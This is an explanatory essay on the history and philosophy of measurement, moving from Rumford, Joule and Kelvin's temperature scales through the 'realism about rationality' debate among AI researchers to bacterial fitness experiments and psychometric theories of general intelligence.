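In 1798 Count Rumford, who supervised the boring of cannon in Munich, reported that he had boiled water without fire. Horses turned a blunt borer against metal in a box of cold water, which warmed by 47°F in an hour and boiled after two and a half. The supply of heat seemed inexhaustible, and Rumford argued that a body could not supply a material substance without limit. Believers in caloric could answer that boring reduced the metal's capacity for heat and squeezed out caloric that was already there, and that two and a half hours of heating did not show the supply was unlimited. Humphry Davy tried to answer the first point in 1799 by rubbing two blocks of ice together until they melted. Water has a greater capacity for heat than ice, so the friction could not have released heat by reducing the capacity.

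James Joule's experiments of the 1840s were more decisive because they measured how much work produces a given amount of heat. He let falling weights turn paddles in water and measured how much the water warmed. Warming a pound of water by 1°F took as much work as lifting 772 pounds by one foot, and other ways of turning work into heat gave similar figures. Work done on a body therefore produces heat, and an engine uses up heat when it does work. The conserved quantity is energy, which includes both heat and work.

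Joule's rate also lets us check Leibniz's claim that the living force lost in a soft collision passes into the motion of the bodies' small parts. If two lumps of clay, each moving at 10 metres per second, collide head-on and stop, they should warm by about a twentieth of a degree.

### Kelvin's two scales

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, acknowledged that Regnault's work had given physicists as good a practical thermometer as they could want, but objected that its scale still depended on the behaviour of one particular substance. He used Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any substance. Carnot had compared an engine to a waterwheel, with heat falling from a hot place to a cold one and doing work on the way. The most work that a unit of heat can do depends only on the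 two temperatures. Thomson therefore defined a degree so that a unit of heat does the same work in falling through any one degree.

By his calculations, the new scale differed considerably from that of the air thermometer. The two were set to agree at 0 and 100, but an air thermometer reading of 50 corresponded to 53.3 on the new scale, and a reading of 200 corresponded to 180.4.

Carnot compared a heat engine to a waterwheel and assumed that it gives out as much heat as it takes in. Joule's experiments contradicted this, and in 1851 Thomson accepted that an engine turns part of the heat into work. In 1854 he replaced his earlier temperature scale with one on which the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. A perfect engine running between the steam point and the ice point gives out 273 of about every 373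 units of heat it takes in and turns the other 100 into work, so those two temperatures are in the ratio of about 373 to 273.

On the second scale, absolute zero lies about 273 degrees below freezing. A drop of one degree on the first scale always lowers the temperature, as measured on the second, by the same fraction. Because repeatedly removing a fraction of a quantity never reduces it to zero, the first scale extends downward indefinitely without reaching absolute zero.

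Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson needed another way to apply the definition. He showed that a gas thermometer would give his second scale exactly if its gas were ideal, meaning in part that all the heat it absorbs while expanding at constant temperature becomes work. An ideal gas would not change temperature when passing slowly through a narrow opening into a region of lower pressure. Joule and Thomson forced real gases through such an opening and measured how far their temperature fell. From this they calculated how much an air thermometer's readings differ from the absolute scale. The air thermometer reads 40.04°C when the absolute scale gives 40, and 299.59°C when the absolute scale gives 300.

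They measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, which were the instruments they wanted to correct. A later method, which the NYU notes credit to Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier and date to 1887, shows why this did little harm. They wrote the gas law as

*pv* = (1 − *φ*)*RT*,

where *p* is pressure, *v* volume, *R* a constant and *T* absolute temperature, and *φ* is a small correction for the gas not being ideal. The Joule–Thomson results gave *φ* = 0.001173(*p*/*p*₀)(*T*₀/*T*)³, with *p*₀ the standard pressure and *T*₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. The formula for correcting *T* thus already contains *T*. But suppose we put in the uncorrected air temperature near 300°C, and it is half a degree out. Then *φ*, which is only about 0.00013 there, changes by about a quarter of one per cent, and the corrected temperature by about 0.0002 degrees. One round has made the error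 more than two thousand times smaller, and the corrected reading can go back into the formula for another. Chang adds that physicists still have to show that the corrections shrink for every gas, and that thermometers with different gases end up in the same place.

### Did the measurements need a theory?

Chang concludes from this history that measurement has no foundation outside itself. Scientists judge a new standard by whether it is more consistent and precise than the old one, and how well it fits the rest of what they know. This allows progress, but Chang does not describe it as getting closer to the truth, because he thinks truth as "correspondence to reality" is out of reach. Eran Tal comes to a related view by studying present-day measurement. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on measurement distinguishes an instrument's reading from the result that scientists infer from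 it. Regnault's gauge showed a pressure in millimetres of mercury, and he needed assumptions about the gas, the expansion of the glass and the air in the connecting tubes to infer a temperature from it.

Kelvin's work supports them, since he replaced one absolute scale with another because the theory of heat had changed. But a theory's fit with the instruments is weak evidence for it. In 1821 Laplace used caloric to argue for the air thermometer. He supposed that a gas of density *ρ*, with free caloric *c* in each molecule, has a pressure proportional to *ρ*²*c*² and a temperature proportional to *ρc*². Pressure is then proportional to density times temperature, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas is a true measure of its temperature. This conclusion is very nearly right and fitted the instruments well, but caloric does not exist. Chang can fairly answer that Joule's results later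 ended the fit.

Thalos (2023), in *The Logic of Measurement*, argues that Chang and Tal conflate two questions. The first is whether a thermometer is accurate on a particular occasion, which she allows may take theory to answer. The second is whether temperature belongs on a given type of scale. She calls settling this second question "certification", and thinks scientists can do this using observation and mathematics, without any theory of heat.

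Thalos's method is conjoint measurement. A fixed amount of gas is hotter at a higher pressure if its volume is constant, and hotter at a larger volume if its pressure is constant. Someone who doesn't know the gas law and can only tell which of two samples is hotter could still discover that pressure 2 with volume 3 is as hot as pressure 3 with volume 2, or pressure 6 with volume 1. If all such equivalences are consistent, a mathematical proof shows that temperature has meaningful differences as well as an order. She admits that changes in heat capacity complicate the comparisons, and proposes holding heat capacity constant over one range at a time.

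But the comparisons do not settle everything that De Luc and Regnault wanted to know, because they come out the same whether temperature is the product of pressure and volume, the square of that product or its logarithm. The method leads most directly to a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of the volume adds the same number of degrees. Kelvin proposed a scale of this kind in 1848 and later gave it up. Thalos would call the choice between these scales a choice of labels. She imagines people who put a logarithmic scale on a tube of orange juice, and points out that their laws would be equivalent to ours, written in other symbols. She is right about the laws. But she also says that temperature has been settled as a ratio scale, one with a meaningful zero, since 1848, and quotes Kelvin's first definition, which provides no such zero. A new theory of heat led to the definition of 1854,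 which introduced the zero.

Thalos has a better case against Tal. She quotes a 2019 paper in which he argues that Regnault had to assume, without evidence, that all his instruments measured temperature. She answers that if two thermometers repeatedly put the same three objects in different orders, at least one of them is not measuring temperature. The water thermometer fails this test near freezing, and an investigator can discover that without any theory. Passing the test is less conclusive, because the temperature of a pan of water and the heat in it rise together as it warms, so instruments measuring either one would put the stages in the same order. The two differ when ice melts, because it absorbs heat without getting warmer. An investigator who never tried melting anything could easily mistake one quantity for the other.

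Isaac accepts Chang's history but thinks it leaves room for realism about measurement. His signs of success are that repeated measurements get closer together and that methods based on different assumptions reach the same value. Scientists can always redefine a category such as "planet" to fit awkward cases, but they cannot remove a difference between two measured values that way. If water boils at 101.2°C in glass and at 100.0°C in metal, as Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported, the difference remains until someone finds an arrangement that eliminates it. Isaac concludes that successful measurements reveal fixed points in the world, which remain even when scientists give up their theories about them.

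Calorimetry is good evidence for Isaac's view. The measured heat needed to melt ice stayed nearly the same when physicists abandoned the caloric theory, whereas the theory's value for absolute zero had never been stable and was abandoned with it. But Isaac goes too far when he says that the pattern of distances between fixed points describes them completely. Kelvin's two scales put fixed points in the same order from cold to hot, but at different distances from each other. Absolute zero is 273 degrees below freezing on one scale and infinitely far below it on the other.

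## Biological fitness, and whether intelligence is more like fitness or momentum

Momentum and temperature both ended up with exact definitions that apply to any body. In September 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence will turn out the same way, and used biological fitness as a contrast. An organism's fitness is roughly its success in leaving descendants. Biology makes little sense without the idea, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo saw excellent reasons to think fitness is too complicated for such an equation, because it depends on the whole organism, all its genes and its environment.

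Ngo expected intelligence to be more like fitness, and he called the opposite view "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate that followed, quotes his description of this view as a mindset in which "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". The name is a little unfortunate, because a realist about measurement could agree with Ngo that no simple theory of intelligence exists.

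### What seems natural to a realist

Ngo listed nine ideas that this mindset makes seem natural:

- A simple and powerful theory describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general.
- There is an ideal decision theory, meaning a correct set of rules for choosing between actions.
- An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, will very likely be an agent with goals.
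- Turing machines (idealised computers) and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output) are fundamental to the theory of knowledge.
- Any given evidence justifies one objective degree of confidence in a claim, even for a thinker with limited computing power.
- Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to people. It proves that ideal reasoners who share their starting assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing.
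- Some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct, as in mathematics.
- It makes sense to ask what humanity would want after an idealised process of reflection, and arbitrary details of the process would not change the answer much.
- Contradictory beliefs or preferences are very bad, even if they have no obvious harmful consequences.

Ngo worried about how far people extend the model behind these claims, though he didn't say that all of them are false. We predict each other's everyday behaviour quite well by assuming that people have consistent beliefs and goals. Ngo asked what happens when someone applies this model to a vastly smarter being. It might work well except in extreme cases, as Newton's physics does when used in place of relativity, or it might be like cavemen using their intuitions about everyday motion to reason about space.

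His main evidence was that every intelligence we know of is messy, including human and animal brains and artificial neural networks. He granted that people can solve many problems their ancestors never faced, which suggests that some general principle is at work. But an animal can also thrive in a new habitat, and that doesn't give anyone a formula for fitness. Still, messiness alone is weak evidence. A jar of gas contains an enormous number of molecules flying in all directions, yet its temperature has an exact definition.

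### How useful a rough theory can be

Abram Demski worked on mathematical theories of rational agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. He objected that Ngo had confused whether something is real with how well mathematics can describe it. Tables and chairs, for example, are real, although nobody has a precise mathematical model of one. He thought that rationality was probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this hardly affected whether to study it, because biologists need the theory of evolution even though fitness is an approximate notion.

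Ngo agreed that he had used the word "real" carelessly, and restated his claim as the view that some concepts work well in ordinary cases but become incoherent when people extrapolate them far. One animal can be fitter than another, but it is hard to say what a perfectly fit animal would be. It might live forever, or have infinitely many children. Einstein learned a lot by imagining what happens near the speed of light, but Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining unlimited offspring. He thought that MIRI was studying intelligence mainly at this kind of extreme. Demski partly agreed, but replied that much of the work was about reasoners with limited computing power and how they improve.

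Ngo also distinguished between knowing how something functions and knowing what it is. Physicists worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that an electric current in a wire is a flow of electrons. He thought research on intelligence should follow the same order, with studies of how it functions leading to a theory of what it is.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked how precise the predictions of such a theory could be. Engineers build complicated things in layers. Someone who writes a search engine doesn't think about the logic gates in the computer's chips, because the gates behave as the theory predicts almost every time. If each layer works 90% of the time, five layers all work together only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 99.99% per layer, they all work together 99.95% of the time. Shah thought that people could use a rough theory to draw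 conclusions directly related to it, but not to build several layers on top of it. For example, the theory of evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but that conclusion is only one step from the theory.

Demski answered that biologists had built on fitness, and gave the theory of kin selection as an example. In its simplest form, a gene for helping relatives spreads if the relative's gain in offspring, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for giving up one offspring to help a full sibling spreads if the sibling gains more than two. Kin selection is a real second layer built on fitness, although it predicts tendencies in populations and is far less dependable than a logic gate. Demski accepted that he and Shah disagreed about whether a theory of rationality could be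 precise enough to build on in this way.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI safety, was more optimistic. She argued that particular things are complicated because of their specific details. A fairly simple theory could describe what continents are like in general, even though no simple theory gives the coastline of Africa. In the same way, the general theory of intelligence could be simple even if every actual brain is complicated.

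Kosoy compared such a theory to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they need. Complexity theory gives programmers hints, though it doesn't supply the best program for a problem. If the number of steps doubles with each extra item, 10 items take about a thousand steps and 50 take about a quadrillion, so a programmer should aim only at small or special cases. Cryptographers use the theory to show that many security systems are safe if a few well-studied conjectures are true. Kosoy remarked that in the 1960s someone might have dismissed cryptography as too messy for theory.

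Ngo doubted that results this general would help much. The theory of evolution implies that species evolve faster when predators are around, but that is little use to someone who wants to build a better bird. Kosoy also argued that intelligence must have a simple theory because we use it to discover physics. Ngo replied that we use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, and mathematics is much more complex than the game. His reply seems logically right to me, but it doesn't address the comparison with cryptography.

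Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, also compares the study of agents to computer science, noting that people invented general-purpose programming languages before they built computers to run them. A critic replied in the comments that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition. The critic also quoted an earlier exchange between Ngo and a commenter, who described two imaginary groups studying the planets. One group insists on a simple rule and guesses that planets move in circles, while the other says that nature is too complicated for rules. The commenter thought that people like the first group would eventually find the answer, even though their first guess was wrong. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically, and that anyone studying what makes people happy or start-ups succeed would do better with experiments.

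Ngo has since changed his mind. In a 2025 comment on Altair's essay, he wrote that he now endorses something very close to realism about rationality and thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He doesn't argue for this position there, so the comment does little to settle the matter.

### Fitness in a flask

The comparison also depends on what fitness is like, and biologists have measured it for decades. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain, in flasks of broth containing glucose. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to fresh broth, where it grows about a hundredfold over between six and seven generations before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, they also freeze samples that they can revive later.

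To measure how much a population has improved, the researchers mix its bacteria with the ancestor and let the two compete for a day. A genetic marker gives their colonies different colours, so the researchers can count each kind before and after. Relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates:

*w* = ln(*E*₁/*E*₀) / ln(*A*₁/*A*₀),

where *E*₀ and *E*₁ are the numbers of evolved bacteria at the start and end, *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the numbers of ancestral ones, and ln is the natural logarithm.

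Suppose each millilitre starts with 250,000 bacteria of each kind, and a day later contains 32 million evolved bacteria and 8 million ancestral ones. The evolved bacteria have multiplied by 128, which is seven doublings, and the ancestral ones by 32, which is five. The relative fitness is 7/5 = 1.4. The evolved bacteria have had 40% more doublings, not 40% more descendants, and now outnumber the ancestral ones by four to one.

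Average fitness rose by about 37% in the first 2,000 generations, and was around 1.5 after 10,000. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that it had reached about 1.7 after 50,000 generations and was still rising, though more and more slowly. A curve with no upper limit fitted the data better than one that levelled off, but bacteria that followed it for 2.5 billion generations would reach a fitness of only about 4.7. Biologists can therefore extend the measured trend a long way without an idea of perfect fitness.

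The frozen ancestor works like a fixed point on a thermometer, because researchers can always go back to it. But if "fitter" means "grows faster in the competition", the fitter strain gains ground by definition, so the test is whether the values from different pairs agree, as with Mach's mass ratios. If strain B has a fitness of 1.3 relative to the ancestor, and strain C has a fitness of 1.1 relative to B, then C's fitness relative to the ancestor should be 1.43.

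Arjan de Visser and Lenski tried this in 2002 with one of the twelve populations. They took samples from 21 points in its history and competed each sample three times against each of five marked strains from different times, for 315 competitions in all. The results generally agreed with what they had calculated from competitions against the ancestor.

Other bacteria fail the test. Some strains of *E. coli* make a poison that kills sensitive strains. Resistant strains outgrow the poisoners because making the poison slows growth, and sensitive strains outgrow resistant ones because resistance slows growth too. As in rock, paper, scissors, each strain beats one rival and loses to the other, so no set of three fitness values can predict all the results.

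Even when fitness values are consistent, they apply only to the environment in which they were measured. All twelve of Lenski's populations lost the ability to feed on another sugar, ribose, within 2,000 generations. If ribose were the only food, the ancestor would grow and the evolved populations would not, so their relative fitness would be about 0 instead of 1.7.

### Measuring without a formula

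These experiments suggest that Ngo slightly misplaced the contrast. Mach could not have written an equation for a stone's mass in terms of its colour, hardness and shape. He defined mass ratios by how bodies affect each other's motion, much as Lenski finds fitness ratios by letting strains compete. Neither measurement needed a formula based on simpler traits. The important difference is that a mass ratio of 3 is still 3 in another laboratory, at another speed and against a third body, while a fitness of 1.7 applies only to one kind of broth.

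Fitness can also appear in exact mathematics without a formula of its own. Daniel Filan, who took part in the debate with Ngo, mentioned the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes between generations. When offspring have exactly the same trait as their parents, it reduces to

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z̄* is the average of the trait, *w̄* is the average number of offspring, and the covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) measures how far the two vary together. Suppose half the parents have size 1 and leave one offspring each, and the other half have size 2 and leave three. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the average size should rise by 0.25. It does, from 1.5 to 1.75. The equation is exact, but somebody has to count the offspring first.

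A quantity can therefore be measurable without a formula that derives it from anything simpler. It can also have a formal definition but be impossible to calculate exactly, like intelligence as defined by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter.

### Starting with a rough definition

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, argued in *What is Intelligence?* that researchers need not wait for a precise definition of intelligence. He gave the example of the term "self-driving car", which people have applied to very different things since the 1930s. It is unclear whether a car that follows a buried cable should count. This vagueness does not seem to have held engineers back. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip. Ten years later, robotic cars finished a 132-mile off-road course given only the route's coordinates.

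The example supports a fairly modest conclusion. According to a footnote, the engineers had precise measures, such as accident rates and the share of a trip a car could drive unaided. They could improve on these without deciding what "self-driving" meant, but they could not tell from them how much each improvement contributed to the final goal.

MIRI's working definition of intelligence starts from "optimization power", an agent's ability to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments. If two agents have equal optimization power, the one that uses far fewer resources seems more intelligent. Muehlhauser therefore proposed "optimization power divided by resources used", but admitted that this was still vague. The formula also requires measuring optimization power on a ratio scale, since an agent that uses twice the resources is equally intelligent only if it has twice the optimization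 power. Muehlhauser suggested fixing a standard set of goals and environments, which would be a step towards such a scale.

### One intelligence or many

A more recent account also centres on the choice of environments. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that AI researchers often hold without stating them. Intelligence realists think that intelligence is a single capacity, and that scientists can discover its principles and rank different systems by how much of it they have. Pluralists think that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no common standard for ranking them.

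Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would work poorly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist can say that ants and people solve the same problem of planning a path in different ways. A pluralist answers that the problem is the same only to an outside observer. Oldenburg and colleagues themselves point out an awkward consequence of pluralism, which is that if any strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes between them.

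The two views lead researchers to read the same results differently:

| | Realist | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|
| Larger AI models score better on many tests | A general ability is growing | Developers have optimised for those tests |
| A model fails at some task | More data, scale or engineering will fix it | The model works in a fundamentally different way from people |
| "X is more intelligent than Y" | Meaningful, even across species | A category mistake |
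| How to test AI systems | Combine scores from many fields | Score each field separately |
| Main risk from AI | Superintelligence | Different harms in different settings |

Many researchers fall somewhere in between. A researcher might believe in a single underlying capacity but test each field separately, because no universal measure is practical yet.

More data could help settle at least one of these disagreements, although Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that it will not, because the two sides differ about what intelligence is. Some researchers reported that abilities such as arithmetic appear suddenly as AI models grow, and realists took this as a sign of real cognitive change. Critics replied that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model gives a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%.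 If its errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11% to 35% and then to 90%. Researchers can check this explanation by scoring the same answers digit by digit.

A realist could average the fitness of Lenski's bacteria over several environments, but the result would depend on the weight given to each. If glucose and ribose count equally, an evolved strain with fitness 1.7 on glucose and 0 on ribose averages 0.85, and the ancestor, with 1 on both, is fitter. If glucose counts for 90%, the evolved strain averages 1.53 and is fitter than the ancestor. The weights would matter much less if the same strains did well on every sugar. In the case of intelligence, people who do well on one kind of mental test do tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor. Oldenburg and colleagues note that realists treat the factor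 as a single real capacity, while pluralists regard it as a useful statistical construct.

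## Human intelligence tests: a stable score with a disputed cause

The idea of a general factor is slightly older than the intelligence test. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman asked whether children who do well at their lessons are also good at telling apart very similar musical notes, lights and weights. He deliberately put off asking what intelligence is. He wrote that science often has to "precisely measure things whose real nature is concealed from view", and gave electricity as an example.

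At a village school, Spearman tested 24 children on the three senses and got three people to rank their intelligence. All nine correlations between a sense and a ranking were positive, but they averaged only 0.38. Spearman knew that rough tests and hasty judgements contain random errors, which pull correlations towards zero. To correct for this, he treated the three senses as three inaccurate attempts to measure one thing, and the three rankings as three attempts to measure another. The sensory tests correlated 0.25 with each other on average, and the rankings 0.55. He divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of these two figures:

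0.38 / √(0.25 × 0.55) ≈ 1.02.

A true correlation can't be greater than 1, so Spearman took the answer to be 1. He concluded that whatever the sensory tests had in common was also what the rankings had in common, and provisionally called it "General Intelligence".

He then tried his formula on a case where he knew the answer. A man and a woman shot at a target with numbered bands, both aiming at the same series of numbers. The correlation was 0.74 between the man's rounds, 0.36 between the woman's, and 0.52 between his and hers. The formula again gives about 1, as it should. This was a good check that the correction removes random error, but it didn't show that a result of 1 can only come from two people aiming at the same target.

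### Four tests and one factor

Spearman's theory is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that four tests, A to D, all draw on a general factor *g*, and that each also draws on something of its own that is unrelated to *g* and to the other tests. A test's loading is its correlation with *g*. If *g* is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the six correlations are:

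| | A (0.8) | B (0.7) | C (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (0.7) | 0.56 | | |
| C (0.6) | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| D (0.5) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the two correlations gives 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168 for A with B and C with D, 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168 for A with C and B with D, and 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168 for A with D and B with C. The products are equal because each contains all four loadings once. Spearman later made this equality his formal test for a single factor.

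An investigator can calculate the loadings from the correlations alone. For test A, multiplying its correlations with two other tests and dividing by the correlation between those two gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, the square of its loading, 0.8. Four loadings have to account for six correlations, so the data can contradict the theory. With ten tests, ten loadings have to account for 45 correlations, much as ten bodies have 45 mass ratios but only nine masses to choose once one body is the unit.

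Spearman's own figures fit fairly well. At a preparatory school, boys' results in Classics correlated 0.83 with French, 0.78 with English and 0.70 with mathematics. French correlated 0.67 with both English and mathematics, and English correlated 0.64 with mathematics. Multiplying the correlation between any two subjects by the correlation between the other two gives 0.53, 0.52 or 0.47, depending on how the subjects are paired. With only a few dozen boys, chance could easily explain the difference.

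But when he compared two tests of Latin with two of French, his formula gave 0.86 instead of 1. The two Latin tests shared something that the French ones lacked. Later psychologists found many such clusters of tests. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that most psychologists now use. The model places *g* above broad abilities, such as processing speed and reasoning with unfamiliar material, to account for the correlations between them.

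### "What the tests test"

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first intelligence test in 1905, to pick out Paris schoolchildren who needed special classes. Akbay's *Psychometric Intelligence Research* traces how the American psychologist Lewis Terman turned it into a test for ranking everybody. Terman's intelligence quotient, or IQ, was a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as the average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests instead compare people with others their own age. They set the average at 100 and usually the standard deviation at 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

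After the United States Army gave its recruits intelligence tests in the First World War, psychologists announced that the average American had a mental age of about fourteen. In the uproar that followed, the journalist Lippmann (1922) warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers.

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote a sentence that critics have quoted ever since: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant it as a starting point, a narrow definition to be used only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition", and he wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence". The definition helped him calm the public. A mental age of fourteen meant that test scores stop rising in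 adolescence, as height does at about twenty. People go on gaining skill and knowledge long afterwards, and some competent army surgeons had scored low.

Research can extend Boring's definition, which makes it closer to Feest's provisional tools than to the operationalism it sounds like, which Bridgman's book set out four years later. In the same article, Boring also went well beyond this definition by comparing intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and special abilities to the machines that use the power. If intelligence is only what the tests test, we can't infer anything about a common source of power behind the scores.

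### From eleven to ninety

Boring believed that intelligence was largely fixed by the age of five. The best evidence on this question comes from Scotland, where almost every child born in 1921 took the same test on 1 June 1932. There were 87,498 of them, according to *Lessons we learned from the Lothian Birth Cohorts of 1921 and 1936* (Deary and Cox, 2024). Another 70,805 children, born in 1936, took it in 1947. Decades later, Ian Deary and his colleagues learned that the records still existed. They traced 550 people from the older group and 1,091 from the younger, most of whom had taken the test at school, and gave them all the same test in old age.

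Intelligence test scores at age 11 correlated 0.66 with scores at age 79 among 486 people born in 1921, and 0.61 among 475 people born in 1936. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that scores at the two ages have in common, about 40%. *The Stability of Intelligence From Age 11 to Age 90 Years* reports a correlation of 0.54 between scores at 11 and 90 for the 106 members of the older group who took the test again at 90. The people who lived that long and volunteered varied less in their scores than Scottish children in general, which lowers the correlation. Correcting for this raises it to 0.67.

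Breit and colleagues combined 205 studies of 87,408 people. When twenty-year-olds were tested twice, five years apart, the average correlation between their scores was 0.76. The correlation was low for preschool children. The researchers found that scores are stable enough for decisions about an individual child only after the age of seven, not five as Boring had thought, and then only for a short time.

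These correlations depend on how people compare with one another, so they would stay the same if everyone's ability rose or fell by the same amount. They also don't show that the score measures one thing. If ten unrelated abilities vary equally and each correlates 0.7 with itself over many years, their total will also correlate 0.7 with itself. The causes of the differences between people don't have to stay the same either. Deary and Cox report that the gene variant APOE e4 had no association with scores at age 11, but was associated with lower average scores when the same people were 79.

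### School, work and survival

Intelligence tests predict school results better than they predict almost anything else. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* (Frey and Niileksela, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 240 studies and more than 100,000 people in which intelligence correlated 0.54 with school grades. That figure is corrected for measurement error and for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability. *Does Students’ Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status* gives correlations of 0.44 with grades and between 0.61 and 0.77 with standardised school tests. Standardised school tests are a lot like intelligence tests, which helps explain the higher figures.

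The estimated correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance has fallen sharply. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put it at 0.51, a figure personnel psychologists relied on for more than two decades. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used only studies from this century, with 40,740 people in 153 samples, and found a correlation of 0.22. The estimated share of the variation in performance associated with test scores thus fell from 26% to about 5%.

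The corrections explain much of the disagreement. The uncorrected correlation in the 2023 analysis was only 0.16. Employers usually judge performance by supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. If their ratings correlate 0.6, a version of Spearman's formula corrects the 0.16 to 0.16/√0.6, or about 0.21. The other correction is for the narrow range of scores among workers whom an employer has already selected with the test. The test predicts performance less well within this group, just as height predicts success in basketball less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* explains that the usual correction for this was often inappropriate.

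*It takes more than meta analysis to kill cognitive ability* defends a higher figure. It argues that employers have long used ability tests in hiring, so workers who were not chosen with the test under study may have been chosen with a similar one. It also objects that the new estimates do not account for job complexity. Both points are reasonable, and 0.22 may be too low, but nobody can work out by how much without knowing how the employers hired these workers.

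Deary and Cox report that Scottish children who scored one standard deviation higher on an intelligence test at age 11 were about 20% to 25% less likely to die of most major causes by their late seventies. Their parents' social class explained little of this. Intelligence test scores clearly predict some things about people's later lives, but this doesn't show what causes the scores. Children's shoe sizes also predict how well they read, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Richardson and Norgate (2015) point out in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* that psychologists have relied on such correlations because they lack a clear model of the mental processes behind the scores.

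### Ten thousand small causes

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general factor. In his theory, the mind has many small, unrelated processes, each test uses a sample of them, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

The four invented tests show how well this works. Suppose there are 10,000 processes, equally important, and that being strong in one makes nobody more likely to be strong in another. Test A uses 6,400 of them, picked at random, B uses 4,900, C 3,600 and D 2,500. On average, A and B have 6,400 × 4,900 / 10,000 = 3,136 processes in common. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use:

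3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56.

This correlation and the other five match those from Spearman's theory, so all three products are again 0.168. Someone could add up a person's strengths on all 10,000 processes and call the total *g*, and test A would correlate 0.8 with it. But the total would summarize the processes, not drive them.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) lists several objections raised by the American psychologist Arthur Jensen, who defended *g* for decades, and the British psychologist Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although they ought to use few processes. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards are similar tasks, but scores on the two often correlate only modestly. Brain damage can destroy one specific ability and spare the rest.

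Spearman's results illustrate the problem with narrow tests. He estimated that telling two notes apart had a loading of 0.94. On Thomson's theory, such a simple task would have to use 0.94², or 88%, of all the mind's processes, which is hard to believe. However, Spearman's estimate came from a few dozen children and a guess at the size of the errors. Van der Maas and colleagues similarly doubt that the findings behind Jensen's and Eysenck's objections are solid.

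### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, which they borrowed from models of species that benefit each other. A large vocabulary helps a child follow more explanations and so learn to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child work out what more words mean. Through such effects, abilities that start out unrelated become correlated as they develop.

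In their equation, an ability *x*ᵢ grows at the rate

*a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢΣ*M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ.

The first part describes growth that is quick at first and stops at a limit *K*ᵢ, which depends on the child's genes and environment. The second part adds the boost from every other ability *x*ⱼ, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the strength of that boost. Growth ends when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ*M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ.

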